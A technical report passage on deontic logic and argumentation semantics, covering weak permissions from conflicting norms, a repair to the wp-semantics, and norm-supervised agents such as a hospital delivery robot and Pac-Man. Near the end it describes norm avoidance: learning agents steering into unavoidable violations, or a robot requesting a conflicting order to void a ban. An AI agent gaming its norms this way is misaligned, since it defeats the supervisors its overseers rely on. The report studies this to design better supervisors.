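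The support for deriving permissions from conflicts is much weaker. The compensation and self-defence cases involve uncertainty about facts. The defendant either was or was not responsible, even if no court can find out, but when two norms conflict, there may be no fact about which of them binds. The offence of forcing a ship to rescue comes from the example, and the court did not apply it. In the actual case, the court resolved the conflict. As the Center for Inter-legality Research explains, it held that the duty to rescue is a rule of customary international law that applies directly in Italy through Article 10 of the Constitution.

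These examples show why a modeller might want to choose a policy for each condition, but they do not establish a default for conditions that mention permission. In none of them did a court leave two norms in conflict, infer a permission, and then apply a third norm because of that permission.

### Questions for the drafter

A modeller who finds the word "permitted" in a norm's condition should ask the drafter what it means. If the drafter is unavailable, the modeller should record their own interpretation as an assumption.

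1. **Must some norm grant the permission, or is the absence of a prohibition enough?** The answer decides between perm and permw in the premise. The same question arises if the norm says "not obliged".
2. **Should the norm apply if one valid norm requires the act and another forbids it?** It helps to give the drafter a concrete case, such as a ship that is under both a rescue duty and a ban.
3. **Would the norm still be appropriate if a court later ranked the two norms, whichever way it ruled?** If so, the drafter could make it independent of the permission. If it would be harmful under one ruling, as keeping clear would be if the ship had a duty to assist, blocking is risky.
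4. **Whom does the norm burden, and can it lead to punishment?** The answer may differ between the person who has the permission and someone else, such as an official who interferes with it.
5. **What should people do until someone resolves the conflict?** A duty to ask the authorities for instructions, for example, could apply whenever the two norms conflict, without anyone having to decide whether the act is permitted.

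## Methods that derive the permission from the conflict

If the drafter answers that an unresolved conflict should leave people free to choose, a reasoner must derive both weak permissions early enough for other norms to use them. The simplest method adds the permissions after computing the grounded extension, which is too late. Defeasible deontic logic instead proves that a prohibition fails. The wp-semantics, which Governatori and Rotolo proposed in 2025, applies the same idea to arguments. As printed, its definition wrongly accepts both sides of a conflict, but a small change corrects this.

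### Adding permissions after the evaluation

A program can compute the grounded extension and then add permw(l) for every literal l whose prohibition is not justified. This removes every double silence, since the last step simply applies the definition of weak permission. The four norms that Governatori and Rotolo use to illustrate free choice show what goes wrong:

```
n1: ⇒ obl(a)       n3: permw(a), permw(¬a) ⇒ obl(c)
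n2: ⇒ obl(¬a)      n4: ⇒ obl(¬c)
```

Here n1 and n2 are unranked, and n3 outranks n4. For instance, suppose a is assisting a vessel in distress and c is radioing the coastguard. If a ship may choose whether to assist, it must radio the coastguard, and this duty overrides a standing order to keep radio silence.

The grounded extension contains neither obl(a) nor obl(¬a), so the program adds permw(a) and permw(¬a). These are exactly the conditions of n3, but the evaluation is over and n3 never applies. What happens to the order of radio silence depends on the program:

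- If the program creates weak permissions only in the last step, there is no argument for the premises of n3 during the evaluation. Nothing then opposes n4, so the ship must keep radio silence.
- If the program includes weak-permission arguments from the start, the arguments for obl(c) and obl(¬c) are both undecided, as explained earlier. The last step adds permw(c) and permw(¬c), so the ship may radio or not.

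Either way, the output includes the ship's free choice about assisting but not the duty that comes with that choice. In the first case, the weaker norm also prevails over the stronger one, which is the result Governatori and Rotolo describe.

One might add the new permissions as facts and evaluate the norms again. On the second pass n3 applies, and obl(c) defeats obl(¬c). But the first pass also added permw(¬c), the permission not to radio, because obl(c) was not yet justified. The program must now withdraw that permission and anything derived from it. To avoid this, it would need to distinguish prohibitions that have definitely failed from those it has not yet established.

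### Proving that a prohibition fails

Defeasible deontic logic draws this distinction because, like other defeasible logics, it can refute a conclusion as well as prove it. A rule is *applicable* if the logic has proved all its premises, and *discarded* if the logic has refuted at least one. Leaving aside obligations given as facts, the conditions that Governatori and colleagues set out in 2012 come to this:

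- The logic proves obl(q) if some rule for obl(q) is applicable, and every opposing rule is either discarded or weaker than some applicable rule in favour of q.
- The logic refutes obl(q) if every rule for obl(q) is discarded, or if some opposing rule is applicable and no rule in favour of q that is still in play outranks it.

The second condition is the same as the first, except that it swaps "some" with "every" and "applicable" with "discarded". A refutation is therefore itself a derivation, so a program does not have to infer it from a failed search for a proof.

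An act a is weakly permitted when the logic refutes obl(¬a). Governatori and Rotolo (2026), in *Judicial Permission*, adopt this as a formal definition. A rule can also use the refutation as a premise, so the logic handles the four norms as follows:

1. It refutes obl(a), because n2 is applicable and n1 does not outrank it.
2. It refutes obl(¬a) in the same way, using n1.
3. Both a and ¬a are now weakly permitted, so n3 is applicable.
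4. It proves obl(c), because the only opposing rule is n4, which n3 outranks.
5. It refutes obl(¬c), because n3 is applicable and n4 does not outrank it.

Until step 3, n3 is neither applicable nor discarded, so the logic derives no conclusion about radioing. It never derives a permission that it later withdraws.

The logic can still leave a prohibition neither proved nor refuted. Take a single rule whose premise is its own conclusion:

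```
obl(¬x) ⇒ obl(¬x)
```

The logic can prove obl(¬x) only by first proving obl(¬x), and can refute it only by first refuting it. Since it can do neither, x is not weakly permitted, even though nothing outside this loop forbids it. In *On ASPIC+ and Defeasible Logic*, Lam, Governatori and Riveret discuss a similar loop and note that a variant of the logic based on the well-founded semantics rejects the looping conclusion. The self-defeating norm permw(x) ⇒ obl(¬x) also leaves the status of x undecided, but it does not disrupt other conclusions as it does under the stable semantics.

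### Speed and team defeat

Governatori and colleagues show that the time needed to compute all the conclusions grows linearly with the size of the rule set. A program can strike out each premise it proves and discard any rule that has a premise it refutes. It doesn't need to build arguments, so the parallel chains of duties in the earlier contract and statute example cause no difficulty.

The phrase "some applicable rule" in the condition for proof has a consequence called team defeat. In an example from Lam and colleagues, a crusader's general and bishop order him to kill the enemy, while his captain and priest order him not to. The general outranks the captain and the bishop outranks the priest, but there is no other ranking. Neither order to kill outranks both opposing orders, but each opposing order is weaker than one of the orders to kill, so the logic proves the duty to kill.

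Defeasible logic also has variants without team defeat, in which a single rule must outrank all its applicable opponents. In these variants the crusader's orders remain in conflict, and both killing and not killing are weakly permitted. A modeller therefore has to decide whether to allow team defeat before asking which conflicts are unresolved.

### The 2004 semantics for defeasible logic

In defeasible logic, a proof is a list of statements that the logic has proved or refuted, and arguments play no formal part. This makes the logic harder to compare with the grounded and stable semantics. Governatori, Maher and colleagues (2004) connected them in *Argumentation semantics for defeasible logic* by giving Dung-style semantics for two defeasible logics, one that propagates ambiguity and one that blocks it. According to Lam and colleagues, the grounded semantics corresponds to the propagating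 logic without team defeat. The semantics for the blocking logic was the first of its kind and needs another relation between arguments besides attack.

In the grounded semantics, an attacker can be ignored only if an accepted argument attacks it. In the blocking semantics, it is enough for the attacker to be "disabled", meaning that some argument with accepted premises attacks one of the attacker's own premises. In the six-rule theory, for example, the argument for obl(q) attacks the argument for obl(¬q), but it depends on obl(p). The argument for obl(¬p) attacks obl(p) and needs no premises. This stops obl(p) from supporting anything, although it does not establish obl(¬p). The argument for obl(q) is therefore disabled, and obl(¬q) stands.

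The 2004 semantics covers ordinary defeasible logic, which has no weak permissions. Governatori and Rotolo add separate conditions for them.

### The wp-semantics

The wp-semantics builds two sets, J for accepted arguments and R for rejected ones. As before, J *supports* an argument if it contains all its proper subarguments, and *disables* one if it supports an attack on a proper natural subargument of it. The remaining conditions are:

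| | Accept it if | Reject it if |
|---|---|---|
| Weak-permission argument | R contains every attacker | J contains some attacker |
| Natural argument | J supports it and, for each attacker, either J disables the attacker or R contains it | R contains one of its proper subarguments, or J supports some attacker |

The sets of accepted and rejected arguments both start empty. In each round, a program tests every argument against the sets from the previous round. The final sets contain every argument accepted or rejected in any round.

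A natural argument fails if it has a supported attacker, even if the semantics never accepts that attacker. Two unranked norms with accepted premises therefore defeat each other. Weak permissions are harder to defeat, because only an accepted prohibition can defeat them. Once both obligations are in R, nothing can defeat either weak permission.

This semantics needs the printed version of attack clause 1, under which a prohibition attacks only the bare weak permission. The corrected clause adds attacks on the arguments built on that permission. Those attacks are unnecessary here because the semantics accepts an argument only after accepting its premises.

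They would also cause a problem in the six-rule theory, where the corrected clause makes obl(¬p) attack the argument for s, which is built on permw(p). Since obl(¬p) has support from the start, the semantics would reject the argument for s in the first round and then accept the permission on which s depends. Governatori and Rotolo nevertheless mention this attack when they accept s.

### The six-rule theory

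The six-rule theory again is:

```
⇒ obl(p)              ⇒ obl(¬p)
obl(p) ⇒ obl(q)       ⇒ obl(¬q)
permw(p) ⇒ s          perm(q) ⇒ t
```

There is also an unrelated fact, a. Each conclusion has only one argument, so the construction can be followed through the conclusions alone. Governatori and Rotolo's published run is:

| Round | Newly accepted | Newly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, obl(¬q), and permw of a, s, t and their negations | obl(p), obl(¬p), obl(q), perm(p), perm(¬p), perm(q), t |
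| 2 | perm(¬q), permw(p), permw(¬p), permw(¬q) | permw(q) |
| 3 | s | none |

In the first round, J is empty, so it supports exactly the arguments without proper subarguments. These include the arguments for obl(p) and obl(¬p), which attack each other, so both are rejected. The arguments for obl(q), perm(q) and t also fail, because obl(¬p) attacks the obl(p) they contain. The argument for obl(¬q) has only two attackers, the arguments for obl(q) and perm(q), and J disables both.

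In the second round, R contains the only attacker of permw(p) and the only attacker of permw(¬p), so both permissions succeed. The permission to do q fails because J now contains obl(¬q). In the third round, J supports the argument for s, which nothing attacks.

The published run accepts thirteen arguments and rejects eight, whereas the grounded semantics accepts only seven and rejects none.

Governatori and Rotolo state several theorems about their semantics:

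- Every theory has exactly one wp-extension, meaning one final pair of sets.
- No argument is both accepted and rejected, and no accepted argument attacks another.
- If two norms with accepted premises require a and ¬a, then both permw(a) and permw(¬a) are justified.
- Every argument that the grounded semantics accepts is also accepted by the wp-semantics.

### An error in the definition of acceptance

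The published run does not match the printed definition. The tests and repair from here on are this report's own calculations.

The problem is the last option in the condition for accepting a natural argument, which allows an attacker to be ignored if R contains it. In the six-rule theory, the attackers of obl(p) are the arguments for obl(¬p) and perm(¬p), and R contains all of them after the first round. The argument for obl(p) has no proper subarguments, so J supports it. It therefore meets the condition, and the second round must accept it. The same reasoning applies to obl(¬p).

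Both obligations are now in J and in R, and they attack each other, contrary to the theorem. The error then spreads:

1. In round 3, J contains obl(p) and so supports the argument for obl(q), which attacks obl(¬q). The semantics now rejects obl(¬q), which it accepted in round 1.
2. In round 4, R contains every attacker of obl(q), so the semantics accepts obl(q) as well.
3. By round 6, it has also accepted perm(q) and t. Every argument in the theory is now in J.

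This amounts to an explosion within the theory. The reasoner ends up with duties to do p and ¬p, duties to do q and ¬q, and every weak permission.

The error does not show up in the published proof because the proof uses a stricter condition than the definition. To show that no argument is both accepted and rejected, Governatori and Rotolo assume that J disables every attacker of an accepted natural argument. They do not consider the case in which R contains the attacker but J does not disable it.

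Their short abstract in *Deontic Logic and Normative Systems* does use the stricter condition, and so does not accept both obl(p) and obl(¬p). But the abstract also lets a set disable an argument by attacking a weak permission inside it, which causes a different contradiction. Take these norms:

```
⇒ obl(p)       permw(p) ⇒ obl(c)
⇒ obl(¬p)      ⇒ obl(¬c)
```

In the first round, the empty set supports obl(¬p), which attacks permw(p). This attack disables the argument for obl(c), so the semantics accepts obl(¬c). It then accepts permw(p), which gives the argument for obl(c) its support, so it must now reject obl(¬c).

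The longer versions avoid this by counting only natural subarguments, but that restriction makes the stricter condition too demanding. In the earlier station example, the duty to put out ashtrays depends on a permission to smoke that has failed, so the ban on ashtrays should stand. However, nothing can disable the argument for that duty, because its only proper subargument is a weak permission, so the semantics would never accept the ban. This may be why the longer versions added the option of ignoring an attacker that is in R, which solves the ashtray case but is too broad.

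The November 2025 workshop version still contains the faulty condition. *Judicial Permission*, published in January 2026, uses defeasible deontic logic and does not revisit the wp-semantics.

### A repair

An attacker may be in R for two reasons. One of its premises may have failed, so that it no longer gives any reason against its target, or its premises may hold while an opposing argument blocks its conclusion. If that opposing argument is the target itself, the target becomes acceptable because of its own attack, which is how obl(p) and obl(¬p) are both accepted.

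The remedy is to count only the failure of a premise:

> Accept a natural argument if J supports it and R contains a proper subargument of each of its attackers.

This fits Governatori and Rotolo's prose explanation that a natural argument is acceptable when its attackers' premises do not hold. The condition no longer mentions disabling, because the rejection rule already covers it. If J supports an argument that attacks a proper natural subargument, the next round puts that subargument in R.

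In the six-rule theory, the semantics now rejects both obl(p) and obl(¬p) in round 1, because each has an attacker with no proper subarguments. In round 2 it accepts permw(p), permw(¬p) and permw(¬q). It also accepts obl(¬q), whose attackers depend on the rejected obl(p). In round 3 it accepts s and perm(¬q), and rejects permw(q). These are exactly the published conclusions, although obl(¬q) is accepted one round later.

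The semantics also gives the intended result for the four norms about radioing. It rejects obl(a) and obl(¬a) and accepts both weak permissions, which support the argument for obl(c). That argument has no successful attacker because n3 outranks n4. The argument for obl(¬c) has a supported attacker and fails, so the ship must radio the coastguard. Governatori and Rotolo list attacks from obl(a) and obl(¬a) on the argument for obl(c), which would cause it to be rejected at the start, but they then treat it as having no attackers, which is correct under the printed clause 1.

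For unranked norms, the theorems hold after the repair:

- **Uniqueness.** The previous sets fully determine each round, and a round never removes anything. This was already true of the printed definition.
- **No argument in both sets.** Consider the first round in which an argument is in both. If it is a weak-permission argument, one of its attackers must already have been in both sets. If it is a natural argument, J must support one of its attackers while R contains a proper subargument of that attacker. That subargument was then already in both sets. Either way, this was not the first such round.
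- **No internal attacks.** J supports every natural argument it contains. Whatever such an argument attacks is therefore rejected, and cannot also be accepted.
- **Permissions from conflicts.** If a norm requires a and its premises are accepted, J supports its argument for obl(a). That argument attacks every argument for obl(¬a), so all of them fail and permw(a) follows. The same reasoning gives permw(¬a), however many norms there are on each side.

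The theorem's claim about the grounded semantics is false if both semantics use clause 1 as printed. Under that clause, the grounded semantics can accept a conclusion built on a weak permission that has failed, as it did with the ship's duty to keep clear. The wp-semantics rejects such conclusions.

The claim becomes true if the grounded semantics uses the corrected clause and the wp-semantics uses the printed one. Suppose that Y attacks an argument in the grounded extension. Then some accepted argument must attack Y. If that argument attacks Y's final conclusion, Y attacks it back, so the algorithm must have accepted another attacker of Y earlier. The earliest accepted attacker must therefore attack a proper subargument of Y. Going through the grounded algorithm round by round, one can show that the wp-semantics also accepts this attacker and so rejects the subargument.

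### Ranked norms and the match with defeasible logic

The repaired conditions closely resemble those of defeasible deontic logic. An argument succeeds if its premises hold and each opposing argument has a failed premise, just as a rule succeeds if it is applicable and each opposing rule is discarded. For unranked norms whose premises form no cycles, the two methods agree on obligations and weak permissions. This agreement supports Governatori and Rotolo's expectation that the wp-semantics will characterise the logic. It also allows a program to compute the results from the rules and build arguments only when someone asks for an explanation.

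The results can differ when rules form a cycle. The rule obl(¬x) ⇒ obl(¬x) alone gives no argument for obl(¬x), because its premise is also its conclusion. The wp-semantics therefore accepts permw(x), whereas the logic gives no answer. Here the argument-based result seems better.

Ranked norms are a more serious difficulty. In the earlier variant of the ship example, a norm permitting the ship to assist outranks the decree, so the grounded semantics accepts the duty to assist. So does defeasible deontic logic, because its team defeat allows the permissive norm, rather than the duty itself, to defeat the decree. But the repaired wp-semantics rejects the duty, because the decree attacks it and the decree's premises are undisputed facts. Both assisting and not assisting then become weakly permitted, even though the permissive norm defeats the decree.

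With such rankings, the wp-semantics no longer extends the grounded semantics. This does not contradict Governatori and Rotolo's theorem, because their definitions do not include ranks, but their four-norm example relies on a ranking. Adding team defeat would take more than another condition, because, as Lam and colleagues explain, an argument would then have to be a set of proof trees instead of a single tree. Until someone works this out, a modeller with ranked norms would do better to use the logic.

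### The cost when doubt should spread

The wp-semantics blocks ambiguity everywhere, so a user cannot derive the permissions alone. In the six-rule theory, deriving permw(p) and permw(¬p) this way also yields obl(¬q), a duty concerning a different act. That duty lapses if a court later rules that obl(p) prevails, while permw(p) and s lapse if the court rules that obl(¬p) prevails. The semantics treats all these conclusions as justified and does not distinguish them from conclusions that no ruling could overturn.

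The wp-semantics can also accept a permission that contradicts a duty found in every stable extension. In the earlier example, two conflicting obligations each lead to a duty to report to the authorities, so every stable extension contains that duty. The wp-semantics rejects both obligations, and with them both arguments for reporting. No argument is then left against permw(¬report), so the semantics accepts a permission to stay silent. A person who relies on that permission will have broken a duty whichever norm a court upholds.

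Defeasible deontic logic offers a choice of proof standards, but switching from the blocking to the propagating standard does not make doubt spread to permissions. *Judicial Permission* defines weak permission under each standard as the refutation of the opposite obligation to that standard. In the same paper, Governatori and Rotolo state that anything refuted under the blocking standard is also refuted under the propagating one. Switching to propagation therefore never removes a weak permission and may add some. A modeller who wants doubt to spread to permissions must instead use −σ, which requires that there be no credible case for the prohibition.

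The paper also matches proof under ambiguity blocking to a preponderance of evidence, a lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt. On that reading, a duty that the wp-semantics derives from a conflict meets only the lower standard, which may be too weak if breaking the duty is a crime.

Governatori and Rotolo plan an argumentation framework that combines the two policies. Until then, a user with unranked norms can run both the grounded semantics and the repaired wp-semantics, and mark every conclusion that only the wp-semantics accepts. The grounded semantics leaves them all undecided, so these are the conclusions that depend on treating an unresolved conflict as if both sides had failed.

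## Using the results in an artificial agent

An agent must use the status that a semantics gives each statement to choose an action. If the prohibition of an act is accepted, the agent must not do it, and if the weak permission is accepted, it may. If both are undecided, the agent has no instruction. Doing nothing can also violate a norm, since a robot ordered both to enter a room and to stay out disobeys the first order by standing still.

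A program therefore needs several parts that no semantics supplies:

- rules for which physical movements count as the acts that the norms mention
- a policy for acts whose status is undecided
- a way to choose among the acts that this policy leaves open
- a record of which part determined each action

### A robot with two orders

Suppose a hospital pharmacy orders a delivery robot to take medicine into a ward. The infection-control team, which has equal authority, orders it to stay out. Two standing norms depend on what the robot may do. If it may enter, it must disinfect its wheels at the door. If it may stay out, it must call a nurse to collect the medicine.

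```
n1: pharmacyOrder ⇒ obl(enter)       n3: permw(enter) ⇒ obl(disinfect)
n2: infectionOrder ⇒ obl(¬enter)     n4: permw(¬enter) ⇒ obl(callNurse)
```

The grounded semantics leaves both orders, both weak permissions and both follow-up duties undecided. In one stable extension, the robot must enter and disinfect its wheels, and in the other, it must stay out and call a nurse. The wp-semantics gives both permissions and therefore both follow-up duties.

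One policy is to refuse any act that the program has not shown to be permitted. The robot then stays outside, just as if it were obeying infection control. But the program has not established permw(¬enter) either, so the duty to call a nurse remains undecided. A robot that performs only established duties will not call one, and the medicine will stay in the corridor. The log should record that entry was undecided and that the robot stayed out by default. If the log lists entry as forbidden, an auditor will assume that infection control's order prevailed and will ask why the robot did not call a nurse.

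The robot could instead treat both options as allowed and let its ordinary task program choose. If that program rewards deliveries, the robot enters the ward. Its follow-up duties depend on where the permissions come from. If the reasoner derives them, as under the wp-semantics, the robot must both disinfect its wheels and call a nurse. If a filter behind the reasoner lets undecided acts through, neither duty arises, and the robot enters with dirty wheels. Logging the entry as "weakly permitted" would be accurate, but an auditor could think that nobody had forbidden it. The log should therefore also name the two orders.

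Choosing one stable extension keeps each order together with its follow-up duty. The program must keep the same extension for the whole task, or the robot may disinfect its wheels, switch extensions, call a nurse and never deliver anything. The log must also record that the program chose an extension, and how. An entry that contains only obl(enter) looks like an established duty, so an audit would find full compliance even though the duty held only in the extension the program chose.

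The last policy is to ask a person with the authority to rank the two orders. The program adds the answer to the rules as a priority and derives the duties in the usual way. If the person says "you may enter" and the program encodes this as a permission that outranks the ban, the robot must enter, just as a similar permission obliged the ship to assist in an earlier example. An audit can then attribute the decision to a named person and will show how long the robot waited. Because the robot does not enter while it waits, asking needs an interim policy and a deadline.

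The table shows which norms the robot turns out to have broken if someone later ranks the orders.

| Policy | What the robot does | Pharmacy prevails | Infection control prevails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | stays out | n1, n3 | n4 |
| Allow both, task program enters | disinfects, calls, enters | none | n2 |
| Allow both, task program stays out | disinfects, calls, stays out | n1 | none |
| Choose the pharmacy's extension | disinfects, enters | none | n2, n4 |
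| Choose infection control's extension | calls, stays out | n1, n3 | none |
| Ask, then follow the answer | waits, then complies | none, but late | none, but late |

If the robot simply refuses, it breaks a norm whichever order prevails. A better interim policy is to stay outside, disinfect the wheels and call the nurse while waiting for an answer, which risks breaking only n1. This works because the robot can carry out both follow-up duties and no norm forbids either. The crew of the Sea Watch 3 had no such option because they could not both assist and keep clear.

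The interim policy also assumes that a late delivery does less harm than an infection. If a patient needs the medicine within minutes, the delay may do more harm, so someone has to judge which harm is greater for each kind of delivery.

### Normative supervisors

Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built a filter for agents that learn by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. At every step:

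1. The agent sends its current state and its possible actions to the supervisor.
2. The supervisor translates these and the norms into defeasible deontic logic, and a theorem prover called SPINdle derives the conclusions.
3. The supervisor removes every forbidden action.
4. The agent takes the remaining action with the highest expected reward.

They tested it on the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player collects food in a maze while avoiding two ghosts. After eating a "power pellet", Pac-Man can eat the ghosts for 200 points each. The added norm forbids this. In *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (2022), the same team reports runs of 1,000 games with an agent that had learned to hunt ghosts:

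| Norms | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 1,608 | 1.74 |
| Eat no ghosts | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.04 |
| Eat no blue ghosts | 89.3% | 1,344 | 0.79, all orange |
| Eat no ghosts, avoid power pellets | 13.9% | 28 | 0 |
| Eat no ghosts, avoid whole areas around power pellets | 0% | −175 | 0 |

The filter almost eliminated the forbidden behaviour without affecting how often Pac-Man won. The fourth row shows a weakness of adding a filter to a trained agent. The policy was learned without the new norm, so it keeps favouring a move that the supervisor blocks. Pac-Man then sometimes stands still until a ghost catches it. A delivery robot could get stuck outside a ward in the same way.

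The supervisor uses the ambiguity-blocking version of the logic. If there were an order to enter and an order not to enter, with neither ranked above the other, both options would therefore be weakly permitted and stay on the list, and the agent would choose between them by expected reward. The design implies this policy of allowing both, but the main Pac-Man tests do not check it because they contain only prohibitions.

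For the same reason, a permissive norm needs no priority to lift a ban here, as it would under the grounded semantics.

Sometimes every available action is forbidden, for example when Pac-Man is in a corridor between two edible ghosts. The supervisor then scores each action by assuming it is obligatory, counting the rules that apply, and subtracting the number that are defeated. It chooses the action with the highest score and uses expected reward to break ties. Neufeld and colleagues took the idea from Kumārila, a seventh-century Indian philosopher, who preferred the norm that conflicts with the fewest others. The score doesn't reflect how serious each violation is. It also depends on how the encoder divides up the norms, since splitting one prohibition into two rules can double its weight.

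SPINdle rarely had to process more than 50 rules, and took 1.1 milliseconds on average and 97 at most. Scoring the forbidden actions took 46 milliseconds on average. These times are short enough for Pac-Man, but the supervisor runs before every action, so a larger set of norms could make it too slow for an agent that has to react quickly.

Another experiment permitted Pac-Man to eat any ghost once it had eaten one. Over 1,000 games it broke the norm 55 times and ate 97 ghosts, compared with about 43 ghosts under the plain ban. Neufeld and colleagues think the extra rewards taught the agent to get into situations where it could not avoid eating a ghost. The rise from 43 forbidden ghosts to 55 violations is small enough to be chance, but the concern is reasonable. The researchers suggest withholding any reward an agent gains through a violation.

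Later work applies the norms during training. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) uses the supervisor's conclusions to decide when to punish the agent as it learns, and *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving* (2024) adds a technique that counts violations. Such training may stop an agent from repeatedly attempting a blocked move, but it does not settle what the agent should learn when two norms conflict. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025), which uses a different logic to impose obligations on learning agents, explicitly leaves conflicts between norms to future work.

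### The Jiminy advisor

The Jiminy advisor is a proposed component that combines the norms of several stakeholders, such as the law, the manufacturer and the user. Liao, Pardo and colleagues (2023), in *The Jiminy Advisor*, named it after Pinocchio's cricket. It looks for a dilemma, meaning two accepted obligations that contradict each other, at four levels:

1. Evaluate each stakeholder's arguments separately and compare the results.
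2. Put all the arguments together, so that one stakeholder's arguments can defeat another's.
3. Pool the norms, so that an argument can combine norms from different stakeholders.
4. Apply special norms that rank the stakeholders in particular circumstances.

The process can stop at the first level without a dilemma. In the main example, a smart speaker overhears evidence of a serious threat. The user's norms require it to protect privacy and also to report threats. The manufacturer wants it to collect data without permission, and it must also obey the law. The second level has two extensions. One contains duties to collect data and report the threat, and the other contains a duty to protect privacy.

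Pooling the norms raises the number of extensions to three, because it creates a new argument. The manufacturer's norm that being registered in Norway counts as doing business there combines with a legal norm that such businesses must follow EU data-protection law. At the fourth level, the law outranks the manufacturer because the device collects data, and outranks the user because there is a threat. This leaves one extension, in which the speaker must comply with the law, follow the data-protection rules and report the threat.

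Liao and colleagues allow several semantics but use preferred extensions in the example. They note that the grounded semantics easily leads to empty recommendations, and that stable extensions may not exist. The grounded semantics has a further drawback for the robot. At the first level, the pharmacy's order and infection control's order each stand alone, so there is a dilemma. At the second level, the grounded extension contains neither obligation, so the dilemma is "resolved" by the paper's definition. The process can then stop with nothing to recommend, before it reaches the ranking norms that could have decided between the orders. With preferred extensions, each order is in one extension, so the dilemma remains and the process continues.

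If a tie remains after all four levels, Liao and colleagues suggest leaving the agent's actions unconstrained, or passing on the obligations from a largest possible set of extensions that do not conflict. They do not say how to choose among such sets, because the choice may depend on the agent and the situation. They assume that stakeholders cannot answer in real time, so the ranking norms must exist in advance. For the robot, one such norm might rank infection control above the pharmacy during an outbreak. It would need the same legal or organisational basis as any other ranking.

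The Jiminy also cannot express n3 or n4, because it builds obligations only from facts, not from permissions. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that a permission can give rise to a new obligation, but consider such cases rare. The third Sea Watch 3 norm is one of them, so anyone using the Jiminy for norms like it would have to extend its language.

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) combines the two approaches in a system called π-NoCCHIO, where argumentation-based advisors supervise a learning agent. The thesis also identifies a problem called norm avoidance, in which an agent learns to game its norms. Deriving permissions from conflicts gives an agent an easy way to do this. If a single ban keeps the robot out of the ward, an equally strong order to enter leaves the ban unjustified. A robot that earns rewards for deliveries could learn to request such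 an order whenever it encounters a ban.

### Planning around a conflict

A supervisor that checks one action at a time may detect a conflict only when the agent can no longer avoid it. *Argumentation-based Reasoning about Plans, Maintenance Goals and Norms* (Shams, De Vos and colleagues, 2019) evaluates whole plans instead. Many earlier planners treated norms as unbreakable and failed if they could not resolve a conflict. In this approach, a plan can violate a norm, and different ways of handling a conflict produce different plans.

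In one example, a program advises an emergency team after an earthquake. The team wants to run a hospital and build a survivors' camp. One norm requires the team to stop distributing water within two time units of detecting contamination. Another forbids it from stopping distribution within three time units of building a shelter.

Suppose the team finishes the shelter at time 5 and detects contamination at time 6. One norm then requires the team to stop the water by time 8, while another forbids stopping it until after time 8. If the team finishes the shelter at time 9 instead, it can stop the water at time 7 and comply with both norms. The camp is not due until time 15, so the delay does little harm. No semantics would yield this solution from the norms alone, because it depends on the order of events.

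Shams and colleagues turn each plan's record of goals and norms into arguments, and apply one of Dung's semantics to determine which plans are justified. They then compare the justified plans to find the most preferred. More than one plan can be most preferred, so a program may still need a rule for breaking ties. Planning does not help the robot at the ward door if every plan has it either enter or stay out. Planning could help earlier, for instance by having the robot ask about the ward before it leaves the pharmacy.

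Deadlines also help agents that can do only one thing at a time. If the duties to disinfect and to call a nurse both apply immediately, the robot breaks one by doing the other first. In the supervisor for Pac-Man, two obligations to take different actions would be impossible to fulfil together. Under the definitions of Shams and colleagues, the robot complies if it starts each action before its deadline.

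### Extracting norms with language models

All these systems need someone to write the norms as rules, which is slow. Language models could speed this up. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) compares how well language models translate legal text into the kind of rules the supervisor uses, including the priorities between them.

*DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 6,232 tasks that require applying explicit rules, in areas such as immigration and housing. A model may answer directly or translate the statute and the facts into Prolog, a logic programming language, and run the result. On the hardest tasks, the best scores were 44.4% for numerical tax questions and, for housing questions, 46.6 out of 100 on macro-F1, a measure that gives rare and common answers equal weight. These results date from April 2026, and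 newer models may do better. A wrong answer can come from a mistranslated rule or from a mistake in applying a correct one, and the scores do not show how often a model misses an exception.

If a model misses the clause that infection control takes precedence during an outbreak, the program finds a tie that is not in the hospital's rules. A person would discover the mistake if the program asked them about ties, but not if it treated both options as allowed. If the model instead invents a priority, the program finds no tie, and the robot enters or stays out with an apparently sound justification. A reviewer should therefore check every extracted priority against the text, even when the program's answers look reasonable.

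Another approach is to learn exceptions from data. Alcaraz presents an algorithm that extracts reasons why a norm might not apply in a given context, so the designer does not have to write them all by hand.

### Limits of the semantics and of the encoding

When an agent behaves badly, its designers need to know whether better rules would help. They can find out by asking an expert who accepts every rule and fact in the program. If the expert would not know what to do, the problem is in the semantics or in the policy added to it.

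More detailed rules about doors and wards will not resolve a tie between two equal orders. They also will not capture how serious a violation is, because the attacks between obl(enter) and obl(¬enter) are the same whether the robot carries vitamins or adrenaline. A ranking can put one norm above another, but it cannot represent one serious violation outweighing several minor ones. For that, the designer needs a separate measure of harm.

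If the expert would object to a rule, or add one, the problem lies in the encoding. For example, when only blue ghosts were off limits, Pac-Man once ate a blue ghost without breaking any rule. The ban applied only to ghosts that were already edible, and this one became edible after Pac-Man had started to move onto a power pellet. Neufeld and colleagues fixed this by adding a norm against moving onto a power pellet while a ghost was nearby.

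Vague terms cause similar trouble. Infection control's order mentions entering, but it may be unclear whether reaching through the door or waiting in the anteroom counts as entering. For Pac-Man, the encoder had to specify that moving north counts as eating a ghost if an edible ghost is close enough to the cell to the north. Unstated rankings cause trouble too. If every nurse knows that infection control has the last word, but nobody encoded that ranking, the program produces a tie that doesn't exist in practice.

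### Explanations

People who work with the robot will want to know why it stopped. To explain a recommended action, Liao and colleagues propose identifying the argument for it and showing how that argument's attackers fail. To explain why the agent did not choose an alternative, the program shows which accepted argument defeats the argument for that alternative.

When an act is undecided, the agent has no winning argument to show, so the most useful explanation is the loop of attacks, found with the diagnostic steps given earlier, and the policy that determined the action. The robot could say, "The pharmacy ordered me to enter, infection control ordered me not to, and neither outranks the other. I wait outside in such cases."

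A good record also helps the designers. Whenever Pac-Man had no compliant action, the supervisor saved a timestamped report of the game's state. Neufeld and colleagues used these reports to show that the full ban was impossible to obey in only two kinds of position.

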